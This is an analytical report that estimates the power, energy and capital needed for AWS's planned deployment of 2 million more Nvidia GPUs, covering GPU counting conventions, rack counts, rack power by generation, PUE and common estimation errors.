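# The power, electricity and capital needed for AWS's 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs

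## What AWS and Nvidia announced

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, runs data centers around the world and rents out their computing power. Nvidia designs most of the chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. Unless stated otherwise, one GPU here means one packaged Nvidia chip, as installed in a server.

On 26 August 2026, AWS and Nvidia said that AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. They gave no power figure, price or list of sites, so the plan's effects on electricity grids and Amazon's finances have to be estimated from what they did disclose.

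### The August plan

Amazon says the GPUs will go into AWS's "global infrastructure", including data centers built around AI computing, which Nvidia calls AI factories. Amazon expects customers to use them for scientific research, business automation, agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and running code) and physical AI (systems that control or simulate machines, such as warehouse robots). The companies also plan to bring Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, to AWS.

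The GPUs will come from three product generations, Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra, according to the trade publication Techstrong IT. Rubin has only recently reached customers. Nvidia announced in its results of 17 November 2026 that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale system that combines 72 GPUs with CPUs and switches in one cabinet and is sold as a single machine. Rubin products brought in about $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, so older products still made up most of its sales. Rubin will probably overtake them by 2027. AWS and Nvidia have not said how the 2 million GPUs divide among the three generations.

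### How it adds to the March plan

The August plan is the second large GPU expansion AWS has announced in 2026. In March, at Nvidia's GTC conference, AWS (2026) said it would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs, including Blackwell and Rubin models, starting in 2026, but gave no end date. Three days later, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck told Reuters that sales would run from 2026 through 2027, according to *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027* (Nellis, 2026). That deal also covers networking equipment and Groq chips, which Nvidia sells for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

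In August, Amazon said that demand had exceeded expectations since March and that it would deploy an "additional" 2 million GPUs. These appear to be on top of the GPUs announced in March, and Techstrong IT reads the statement the same way. The total would then be more than 3 million from 2026 through 2028.

The two plans overlap in 2027, but AWS spoke of deployment and Buck spoke of sales, a distinction that the technology news site BTW Media also draws. A GPU that Nvidia sells in late 2027 may not run until 2028. If AWS installed both batches at an even pace, it would add about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 (half a million from the March plan and a million from the August plan) and a million in 2028. This split is only an illustration, because the companies have published no yearly schedule.

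Two million GPUs spread over 2027 and 2028 works out at one every 32 seconds, a little under half the rate at which Amazon is currently installing AI chips. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. Converge Digest gives a similar figure from Amazon's earlier first-quarter results, more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months.

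So the number of chips alone is no reason to doubt the plan. But the comparison is loose, because Amazon's count includes all AI chips, including its own Trainium chips. Trainium chips and Rubin GPUs need different amounts of power and different buildings, so Amazon could keep installing chips at the same rate and still run short of electricity.

### Government GPUs and the link to Trainium

AWS and Nvidia also plan to build AI factories with 100,000 GPUs for the US government. The factories will handle federal and national-security work at Impact Level 6 and above. Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's standard for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret.

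Amazon does not say whether these 100,000 GPUs are among the 2 million, and it lists the two figures as separate points. Trade publications have generally treated the government GPUs as part of the package. Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* places them within "the expanded deal", and TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* describes them as included in the plan. Both phrases could refer to the whole partnership, of which the 2 million GPUs are one component. If the government GPUs are extra, the total is 2.1 million. That difference of 5 percent is much smaller than the uncertainty about how much power each GPU needs, so the estimates that follow use 2 million.

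The announcement also covers Amazon's Trainium chips. At its re:Invent conference in 2025, AWS had said that future Trainium chips would support NVLink Fusion. NVLink is Nvidia's high-speed connection between chips, which lets the processors in a rack work together as one machine, and NVLink Fusion opens it to chips from other companies. In August the partners announced that Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, will also work with Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory, a type of fast memory that sits beside the processor. Amazon expects this to give Trainium faster and more power-efficient memory, and to let Trainium chips and GPUs share a rack design.

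Trainium chips do not count toward the 2 million GPUs, even when they use Nvidia's connections or memory. But they will use building space and electricity that the GPUs also need. A shared rack design would also make it harder for outsiders to estimate from a building's size or grid connection how many GPUs it holds.

### What the companies left out

The announcement omits most of what an estimate of power or cost requires:

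- **Price.** The companies gave no total value and no price per GPU. They also kept the financial terms of the March deal private.
- **Power.** They gave no figure in megawatts or gigawatts. Amazon does publish such figures for some of its Trainium agreements: Converge Digest lists about 2 gigawatts for OpenAI and up to 5 gigawatts for Anthropic.
- **Sites.** "Global infrastructure" could mean any AWS location. The government GPUs are the only ones tied to a country.
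- **Schedule.** The 2 million could arrive evenly over the two years or mostly in late 2028.
- **Product split.** The three generations differ in power use and in price, so the mix affects every later estimate.
- **Ownership of the buildings.** AWS builds its own data centers and also leases space. If it leases, another company pays for construction and AWS pays rent.

### How firm is the commitment?

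The summary of Amazon's account says AWS "will deploy" the GPUs, but the body says the companies "plan to deploy" them. The weaker phrase is safer to rely on because a plan can change, and this one has no stated penalty for falling short. Deploying GPUs also doesn't necessarily mean buying them, though Fierce Network called the plan an "order" and a TechRadar headline described Amazon as "buying" the GPUs. The March plan has somewhat firmer support because Reuters described a deal to buy 1 million GPUs and a named Nvidia executive said when the sales would take place.

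The binding purchase commitments that Amazon has reported for 2027 and 2028 are too small to pay for 2 million GPUs. In its annual report for 2025, the note *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $84.8 billion in unconditional purchase obligations at the end of that year, of which $8.9 billion was due in 2027 and $7.2 billion in 2028. These sums cover energy, software and digital media as well as property and equipment. Even if Amazon spent all $16.1 billion from those two years on GPUs, it would have only about $8,000 per GPU, far less than a current data-center GPU costs.

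That table predates both GPU plans, so it cannot show whether Amazon has since signed a contract. A firm order for 2 million GPUs should produce a very large jump in the 2027 and 2028 figures in the next annual report, which Amazon usually files in early February. If there is no jump, AWS could still have ordered all the GPUs, because the table excludes open orders that Amazon can generally cancel.

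Later disclosures can easily mislead on this point. In its results of 29 October, Amazon (2026) named Nvidia among the companies with which it had signed new AWS agreements. The same list includes Verizon, Stripe and NATO, which are customers of AWS, so the entry may well refer to cloud services that Nvidia is renting from Amazon. Two very large "commitments" figures also appeared in the autumn:

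- Amazon reported $578 billion at the end of September. This is its backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for and Amazon has not yet delivered, as EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) explains.
- Nvidia's commitments reached $540 billion in November. Shilov describes these as Nvidia's own commitments to its suppliers and customers.

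Neither figure is money that Amazon has promised to spend on GPUs. A binding purchase of the 2 million remains unproven.

The 2 million figure is best read as a serious target, though AWS could still raise, delay or cut it. Amazon raised its target less than six months after the March announcement, and it projects that AWS revenue will grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, when the GPUs are due. AWS would struggle to grow that fast without much more computing capacity. Jensen Huang, who put his name to the announcement for Nvidia, has since stepped down as chief executive, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is filling the post for now, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Kress has said that Nvidia's product roadmap is on track.

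### Power, energy and cost

Converting a number of GPUs into gigawatts and dollars requires a few basic quantities. An imaginary rack of computing equipment with round numbers can illustrate all of them.

**Power and energy.** Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts for ten hours uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. At the scale of the AWS plan, power is measured in gigawatts (GW) and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt drawn all year comes to 8.76 TWh. A grid connection has to handle the highest power a site will draw, while fuel use and most of the electricity bill depend on energy.

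**IT power and site power.** The rack's 100 kilowatts is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. The data center also uses electricity for cooling and loses some when it converts the grid's high voltage to the low voltage that chips use. If cooling and losses add 20 kilowatts, the site power is 120 kilowatts. News reports often give a figure in gigawatts without specifying whether it is IT power or site power.

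Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. In the example it is 120 divided by 100, or 1.2. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Operators usually publish PUE as an annual average, which is lower than the PUE on a very hot afternoon, when the cooling system uses more power. The grid connection has to be large enough for that afternoon.

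Equipment rarely runs at its maximum all year. **Load factor** is the average power drawn over a year divided by the planned maximum. If the site is planned for 120 kilowatts and averages 96, its load factor is 0.8, and it uses about 841,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon expects its capex to be about $220 billion in 2026. Running costs recur for as long as the equipment operates. If the imaginary rack costs $4 million and lasts five years, that is $800,000 for each year of use. Its electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $67,000 a year. A company that leases its data center pays for the building monthly instead of all at once.

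### From a count to a cost

The same steps apply to the whole plan. The number of racks and the site power both follow from the number of GPUs, and the site power then goes into the estimates of energy and cost:

1. **Count:** number of racks = GPUs ÷ GPUs per rack
2. **Power:** site power = GPUs × IT power per GPU × PUE
3. **Energy:** annual energy = site power × load factor × 8,760 hours
4. **Cost:** capital cost = GPUs × equipment cost per GPU + site power × cost of buildings and power equipment per gigawatt

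In these formulas, IT power per GPU and equipment cost per GPU both include the GPU's share of everything else in the rack, such as CPUs, memory and switches.

With 2 million GPUs, each extra kilowatt of site power per GPU adds 2 GW to the total, or about 17.5 TWh a year at full load. Each extra $10,000 of equipment cost per GPU adds $20 billion. The number of GPUs matters most because all four results depend on it, and that number depends on what Nvidia and AWS mean by "one GPU".

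## What counts as one GPU, and how many racks 2 million would fill

Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin data-center packages each join two pieces of silicon, called dies, and their memory into one part. "2 million GPUs" could therefore mean 2 million packages, or 2 million dies in 1 million packages. The second reading would roughly halve the number of racks, the power and the cost.

Amazon did not define "GPU" in its August statement. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) repeated the 2 million figure on 1 December, also without defining the term. The best evidence for what counts as one GPU is how the two companies count them elsewhere, but Nvidia has changed its method twice.

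### How Nvidia has counted

Nvidia names its racks after the number of GPUs that NVLink connects. The Blackwell rack, NVL72, has 72 GPU packages. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that from the Rubin generation onward the number would count dies instead of packages. He apologized on stage for the change, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. The first Rubin rack, which would still have 72 packages, became the NVL144. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, called this a new rule of "Jensen math" and predicted that it would need constant clarification.

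Huang also counted dies when he talked about sales. In an October 2025 keynote, he said Nvidia expected to sell 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs through 2026. He had just explained that each Blackwell has "two GPUs in it in one large package" (*NVIDIA at GTC October* transcript), so the forecast was for about 10 million packages. Huang compared it with the 4 million GPUs Nvidia sold from the previous generation, Hopper. Each Hopper package has one die, so the increase was fivefold in dies but two and a half times in packages. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) also gives the forecast as 20 million GPUs, and anyone who takes that to mean packages will count twice as many as Huang forecast.

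Nvidia soon went back to counting packages as GPUs. When Nvidia (2026) launched Rubin in January, it called the rack the Vera Rubin NVL72. In an editor's note on an older post about rack designs, Nvidia describes the switch from NVL144 to NVL72 as a "branding change". The same post still says that Kyber, a rack planned for Rubin Ultra, will hold 576 GPUs. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that this number counts dies, with four in each of 144 packages.

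As a result, NVL144 and NVL576 have each referred to two different machines:

| Name | Number refers to | Packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | Packages | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 (2025 name) | Dies | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026 name) | Packages | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2025 name, one Kyber rack) | Dies | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (2026 name, one Kyber rack) | Packages | 144 | 288 or 576 |
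| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2026 name, eight linked racks) | Packages | 576 | 1,152 or 2,304 |

The last two rows give two die counts because Nvidia has reportedly cut Rubin Ultra from four dies per package to two.

### Why packages are the likelier reading

AWS counts each package as one GPU when it describes its own products. AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) lists 72 Blackwell GPUs with 13.4 terabytes (TB) of memory in total, or 186 gigabytes (GB) per GPU, which is close to the 192 GB or so in a Blackwell package. If the 72 were dies, the system would have 36 packages and about 6.9 TB.

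The same test works for Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 GB per package. Two days after the August announcement, AWS (2026) made a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 2.1 TB of memory available in two more regions. Eight dies would have only about 1.2 TB. The timing also fits counting by package, because Nvidia had been using package-based names for more than seven months by August.

The companies very likely meant 2 million packages, because AWS will rent these GPUs to customers and describes them to customers by package. They may have meant dies instead, since Huang, who also put his name to the August plan, counted dies when he gave another large total, 20 million.

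In the October keynote, Huang described a whole rack as "one GPU". That meaning cannot apply here, because 2 million racks would hold 144 million packages, about 14 times as many as Nvidia forecast it would sell through 2026.

### From GPUs to racks

The two readings give these rack counts:

- **Packages:** 2,000,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 27,800 racks
- **Dies, two per package:** 1,000,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 13,900 racks

Spread evenly over two years, 27,800 racks is about 270 a week. In his March 2026 keynote, Huang said Nvidia's supply chain could make thousands of Vera Rubin systems a week (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, AWS would need at most about an eighth of that output. Other customers want those racks too, but rack assembly shouldn't limit the plan.

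AWS won't put every GPU in a 72-GPU rack. It also rents out servers with eight GPUs, and 2 million GPUs would fill 250,000 of those. The number of racks needed for these servers would depend on how many AWS could power and cool in each rack. The 27,800 figure is therefore a rack equivalent, useful for estimating power and cost but not a forecast of how many racks AWS will install.

### The three generations

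| | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | 4 as first shown, reportedly now 2 |
| Memory per package | 288 GB | 288 GB, of a faster type | 1 TB with four dies, probably about half that with two |
| Packages per rack | 72 | 72 | 72 in the current rack, 144 in Kyber |
| Availability | On AWS since December 2025 | On AWS since December 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

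Counting dies, packages or racks does not show that Rubin is much faster than Blackwell Ultra. AWS made its first Rubin systems generally available on 1 December 2026, as rack-scale P7-VeraRubin UltraServers and smaller P7-Rubin instances (an instance is a server that AWS rents out). Buck puts the UltraServers at 2.3 times the GPU compute of the Blackwell Ultra version, and the smaller instances at 2.6 times.

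The 2.3 figure matches Nvidia's specifications for training. Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's training compute and 5 times its inference compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Blackwell Ultra has 1.5 times Blackwell's compute, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). Dividing 3.5 by 1.5 gives 2.3 for training, and the same calculation gives 3.3 for inference. At 2.3 times, 2 million Rubin GPUs would do the work of about 4.6 million Blackwell Ultra GPUs in the same number of racks.

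### Rubin Ultra's unsettled design

Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra in March 2026 as a package with four dies and 1 TB of memory. Nvidia planned to put it in the Kyber rack, which holds 144 packages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. Kyber's computing boards stand upright and plug into a large circuit board that replaces the cables of earlier racks. A cabled version would need more than 20,000 cables.

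In July, SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, because that circuit board was hard to manufacture. Trade analyses describe the board as a stack of 78 layers, close to a square meter in area. SemiAnalysis also said Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design of two current racks bolted back to back, after its largest customers objected. Nvidia had replaced the four-die package with a two-die one the week before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

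Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," without saying whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that suppliers in Taiwan thought a Kyber delay was unlikely to change the chip roadmap. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that in November the roadmap still had Rubin Ultra arriving in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. That gives a year for Rubin Ultra but doesn't settle which rack it will use.

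In his March keynote, Huang said Nvidia would offer Rubin Ultra in Oberon, the current 72-package rack design, as well as in Kyber. Rubin Ultra can therefore ship before Kyber is ready. The safest assumption is 72 two-die packages per rack in 2027, with Kyber racks possible in 2028.

The smaller package also means less computing power per GPU. Nvidia plans to make up for this by placing two-die packages in pairs on the board, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*. Silicon that would have counted as one GPU in March would then count as two, and a Kyber rack might hold more than 144 packages. AWS announced its 2 million GPUs in August, after these reports, so it was probably counting the smaller package. If Rubin Ultra has four dies after all, each GPU will need far more power and cost more.

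### Could smaller GPUs be in the count?

AWS also rents out smaller Nvidia GPUs in its G-series instances, which handle graphics and lighter AI work. G7 servers have up to eight RTX PRO 4500 GPUs (AWS, *Amazon EC2 G7 instances are now generally available*, 2026). G7e servers have up to eight of the larger RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, each with 96 GB of memory (AWS, *Amazon EC2 G7e instances are now generally available*, 2026). That is a third of the memory in a Rubin package.

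The March plan could have included these GPUs, because AWS said it included Blackwell GPUs and the RTX PRO models use the Blackwell architecture. The August plan appears narrower. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs* lists only Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra, as does Techstrong IT, and neither RTX PRO model belongs to those generations. StorageReview also presents the G7 servers as an expansion of AWS's current Blackwell fleet. However, Amazon's own statement names no generations, so AWS could still count some G-series GPUs toward the total.

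If smaller GPUs made up a tenth of the 2 million, the remaining 1.8 million large GPUs would fill 25,000 racks, and the 200,000 smaller ones would fill 25,000 ordinary eight-GPU servers. If smaller GPUs made up a quarter, the large ones would fill about 20,800 racks. The estimates that follow assume there are no smaller GPUs. Including any would lower the estimates, because smaller GPUs also use less power and cost less.

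### Three product mixes

There is no published split among the GPU generations, so estimates of power and cost need a range of plausible mixes. The shares below are judgments based on what Nvidia is shipping now and when it expects to ship the rest. At 72 GPUs per rack, each mix needs about 27,800 racks. The last column shows the effect of putting every Rubin Ultra GPU in a 144-package Kyber rack instead.

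| Mix | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Racks if all Rubin Ultra is in Kyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Blackwell Ultra | 1.2 million (60%) | 0.6 million (30%) | 0.2 million (10%) | 26,400 |
| Mostly Rubin | 0.4 million (20%) | 1.2 million (60%) | 0.4 million (20%) | 25,000 |
| Large Rubin Ultra share | 0.2 million (10%) | 0.8 million (40%) | 1.0 million (50%) | 20,800 |

The mostly Rubin mix is the most likely. Rubin is already on sale at AWS and will be available throughout both years. Kerravala describes its launch as the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history, with the largest cloud companies bringing it into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks took. Some Blackwell Ultra GPUs would still arrive early in 2027, and Rubin Ultra would follow later.

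A mix of mostly Blackwell Ultra would require AWS to keep installing an older product well into 2028. That could happen if Rubin supplies ran short, or if AWS had many buildings designed for the older racks. Huang said in March that Nvidia would build both kinds of rack at the same time, and AWS was still bringing Blackwell Ultra to new regions in August. Even so, this is the least likely of the three mixes, because Rubin offers customers more than twice the compute per GPU.

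The large Rubin Ultra share depends on Nvidia keeping to its schedule. If AWS installed a million GPUs each year, almost all of the 2028 GPUs would have to be Rubin Ultra, unless large numbers of them arrived in 2027. The mix is more plausible if AWS takes most of the 2 million late in 2028. If Kyber also ships that year, the Rubin Ultra GPUs would be split between Kyber and Oberon racks, and the total would be between 20,800 and 27,800 racks.

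## Estimating the power the GPUs need

The 2 million GPUs would need about 7 gigawatts (GW) of site power if each GPU is one package and most of them are Rubin. Other reasonable inputs give anywhere from 5 to 10 GW. All of these figures come from one formula:

**site power = number of GPUs × rack power per GPU × (1 + share for equipment outside the GPU racks) × PUE**

Rack power per GPU is the power of a full rack divided by 72. The next term covers computing equipment in other racks, mainly network switches and storage, which the earlier, simpler formula left out. PUE then adds cooling and electrical losses.

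The result is the power AWS must have available when all the GPUs are working hard.

### Rack power by generation

Companies already run Blackwell Ultra racks, and published figures for their power agree fairly well. AlgeriaTech's *A Single Rack With More Compute Than Entire Data Centers* gives 132 to 140 kilowatts (kW) for an NVL72 rack, with peaks of up to 155 kW. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives about 140 kW.

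SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 2.12 kW per GPU, or 153 kW for 72 GPUs, including a share of the cooling. Dividing by a PUE of 1.15 to remove the cooling leaves about 133 kW.

A working value of 140 kW is consistent with all three sources. The 155 kW peak is a high estimate because, according to DatacenterDynamics, Nvidia says operators using its newer power systems don't need to size their supply for short peaks.

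The power figures for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack are less certain. Hashrate Index lists about 190 kW in the lower-power Max Q setting and about 230 kW in the higher-power Max P setting. The server maker 2CRSi gives roughly the same range in *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. But these sources may not be independent. The cloud company Spheron notes that Nvidia publishes no power figure for the rack, and traces both figures to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo.

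The upper figure is better supported. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling sized for 227 kW per rack. Supermicro builds these racks, so it has to know how much heat they give off, although its cooling may include some margin.

We assume 210 kW per rack, halfway between the two settings. If AWS ran 1.2 million Rubin GPUs at 230 kW per rack instead of 190 kW, it would need about 0.8 GW more site power.

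AWS also rents out Rubin GPUs in smaller servers. According to 2CRSi, a server with eight Rubin GPUs uses about 24 kW, or 3 kW per GPU. The full rack uses 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU, so the split between racks and smaller servers should barely change the total.

**Rubin Ultra.** Huang gave the best-known figure, 600 kW per rack, in March 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics. Engineering notes by Lockwood list seven 110 kW power shelves in the rack, enough for 600 kW with one shelf to spare. But that figure was for a Kyber rack of 144 packages with four dies each, so it comes to 4.2 kW per package, or 300 kW for every 72 packages.

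The reported switch to two dies casts doubt on that figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* attributes the switch to manufacturing concerns. Halving 300 kW would give 150 kW per 72 two-die packages, which is less than the ordinary Rubin rack needs and so implausible for a faster product with the same number of dies and more memory.

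A better guide is the step from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, which raised rack power from around 120 kW to 132–140 kW, according to AlgeriaTech. The same proportional rise from 210 kW gives 231–245 kW. The working value is therefore 240 kW, which is below the 250 kW ceiling that Spheron describes for the newest liquid-cooled racks.

| Power per 72 packages | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, two dies |
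|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 132 kW | 190 kW | 190 kW |
| Working value | 140 kW | 210 kW | 240 kW |
| High | 155 kW | 230 kW | 300 kW |
| Working value per GPU | 1.9 kW | 2.9 kW | 3.3 kW |

The Rubin Ultra column is the weakest, because it rests on an inference about a product that Nvidia has not yet shipped.

### Equipment outside the GPU racks

Thousands of GPU racks need network switches to connect them, storage, and computers to manage the system. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, adds 14 percent for this equipment. The figure comes partly from Nvidia's reference design for the original Blackwell rack.

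The percentage is probably lower for Rubin. Fourteen percent of a 120 kW Blackwell rack is about 17 kW, which would be 8 percent of a 210 kW Rubin rack. Rubin systems will probably need faster switches that use more power, so 10 percent is a reasonable estimate, with a range of 8 to 14 percent.

That range assumes AWS adds no large groups of CPU racks to run AI agents. If it does, the share could be higher.

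### AWS's PUE

AWS's data centers had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2025, down from 1.15 in 2024, according to Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*. Amazon compares this with averages of 1.25 for public clouds and 1.63 for companies' own data centers.

PUE varies widely between AWS locations. AWS has reported a PUE of 1.04 for its best region, while its *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.23 for London. Without a list of sites, the global average is the best starting point.

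However, 1.14 is an annual average, and Epoch AI uses a higher peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Amazon. New buildings for liquid-cooled racks may have a lower peak PUE. Hashrate Index says the Vera Rubin rack can use cooling water at 45°C, which is warm enough that operators in most climates don't need chillers, the refrigeration machines that use much of a cooling system's electricity.

These two effects act in opposite directions, so this estimate uses a PUE of 1.15, with a range of 1.10 to 1.20. Leased buildings could raise it, because Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for operators that are not hyperscalers. If AWS put a quarter of the GPUs in such buildings and the rest in its own at 1.15, the overall PUE would be about 1.21.

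### A worked case

The calculation is easiest to follow with a round 200 kW per rack:

1. **Rack power per GPU:** 200 kW ÷ 72 = 2.78 kW
2. **All GPU racks:** 2.78 kW × 2,000,000 = 5.56 GW
3. **With 10 percent for other computing equipment:** 5.56 GW × 1.10 = 6.11 GW of IT power
4. **With cooling and losses:** 6.11 GW × 1.15 = 7.03 GW of site power

Cooling, electrical losses and equipment outside the GPU racks together add about 1.5 GW, a little over a quarter of what the GPU racks draw.

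The estimate is easy to update with new rack figures. Each extra 10 kW per rack adds about 0.35 GW of site power, and each 0.01 increase in PUE adds about 0.06 GW.

### Results for each product mix

The next table applies the formula to the three product mixes described earlier. The low column uses the low value for every input, and the high column uses the high value for every input.

| Case | Average power per 72 GPUs | Low | Working value | High |
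|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Blackwell Ultra | 171 kW | 5.1 GW | 6.0 GW | 7.3 GW |
| Mostly Rubin | 202 kW | 5.9 GW | 7.1 GW | 8.7 GW |
| Large Rubin Ultra share | 218 kW | 6.1 GW | 7.7 GW | 9.8 GW |
| Mostly Rubin, if "GPU" means a die | 202 kW | 2.9 GW | 3.5 GW | 4.4 GW |

The mostly Rubin mix is the most likely, so 7.1 GW is the best single estimate. The estimate's low and high values are less likely than they look, because every input would have to be off in the same direction.

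Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most. Each row below starts from the 7.1 GW estimate:

| Input | Values tried | Site power |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "GPU" | Die or package | 3.5 or 7.1 GW |
| Rack power | Low to high for all three generations | 6.3 to 8.0 GW |
| Product mix | Mostly Blackwell Ultra to large Rubin Ultra share | 6.0 to 7.7 GW |
| PUE | 1.10 to 1.20 | 6.8 to 7.4 GW |
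| Equipment outside the GPU racks | 8% to 14% | 7.0 to 7.4 GW |

The meaning of "GPU" has by far the largest effect, though the die reading is unlikely.

Rack power is the next-largest source of uncertainty, with a spread of 1.8 GW. Rubin and Rubin Ultra each account for about 0.8 GW of that spread, and Blackwell Ultra accounts for less than 0.2 GW. An official power figure for the Vera Rubin rack would therefore improve the estimate more than a better PUE estimate would.

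The table doesn't cover the possibility that Nvidia brings back the four-die Rubin Ultra. If each die ran at Rubin's current power, 72 packages would draw about 420 kW, and the mix with a large Rubin Ultra share would need nearly 11 GW. Huang's 600 kW figure implies much less power per die than Rubin's current level, so Nvidia may have planned to run the dies more slowly, or it may have raised Rubin's power since Huang gave that figure.

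### Common errors

The most common shortcut is to multiply the number of GPUs by the chip's rated power. SemiAnalysis lists Blackwell Ultra at 1,400 watts, which would give 2.8 GW for 2 million GPUs. The full formula gives 4.9 GW.

Epoch AI used the original Blackwell rack to calculate how much power the shortcut leaves out. Other parts inside the servers add 53 percent to the power of the GPUs, computing equipment outside the servers adds 14 percent to the servers' total, and a typical peak PUE of 1.4 adds 40 percent to the power of all the computing equipment. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt of rated GPU power (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4). With Epoch AI's PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, it needs 2.09 watts.

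It is also easy to **count cooling twice**. SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.12 kW per Blackwell Ultra GPU already includes a share of the cooling, so multiplying it by PUE would overstate the power 2 million GPUs need by about 0.6 GW. The risk is greatest with figures labeled "all-in" or "per megawatt," and with gigawatt figures for a whole campus. PUE should be applied only to figures that don't already include it.

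Another error is to **mix rated power with average power**. A rack's rated power is the most it should draw, and a large group of racks rarely reaches its combined maximum. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) says that Nvidia's power-management software can fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power budget. If AWS achieved the full 40 percent, it could run 2 million GPUs on about 5.1 GW instead of 7.1 GW.

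That is Nvidia's best case for its own product, so the working estimate doesn't rely on it. But it shows that AWS could install the GPUs with a smaller power supply than their rated power would require.

Average power belongs in estimates of annual electricity use. Entering it in this formula and then applying a load factor subtracts the same idle time twice. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, similarly warns that its estimate of generative AI's power use is for consumption, and that operators have to build more capacity than that.

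Finally, **contracted power** may not be available for years. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease a data center campus in Ohio, with Nvidia guaranteeing part of the financing. News reports described the same campus with several different numbers:

- **10 GW** is the size in the headline of Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.
- **8 GW** is the most computing capacity the campus should eventually have, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.
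- **4.25 GW** is the first phase, which Nvidia is backing, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.
- **0.8 GW** is the part that OpenAI expects to become available first, in 2028. Hong reports that the rest will need new power plants and transmission lines.

Counting all 8 GW as running in 2028 could overstate that year's power by a factor of ten. The 8 GW figure may be IT power and the 10 GW figure site power, since cooling and losses could add 25%.

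The estimate of seven gigawatts for AWS is the power the GPUs would need once all of them are running, which may not be until the end of 2028 or later.

### Checking the result against other figures

A few deals and designs specify both a number of GPUs and an amount of power. The best known is the letter of intent that OpenAI (2025) announced with Nvidia in September 2025, for at least 10 GW of data centers with "millions of GPUs." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pact* reports that Huang told CNBC 10 GW was equivalent to 4 to 5 million GPUs. That is 2.0 to 2.5 kW per GPU, so 2 million GPUs would need 4 to 5 GW.

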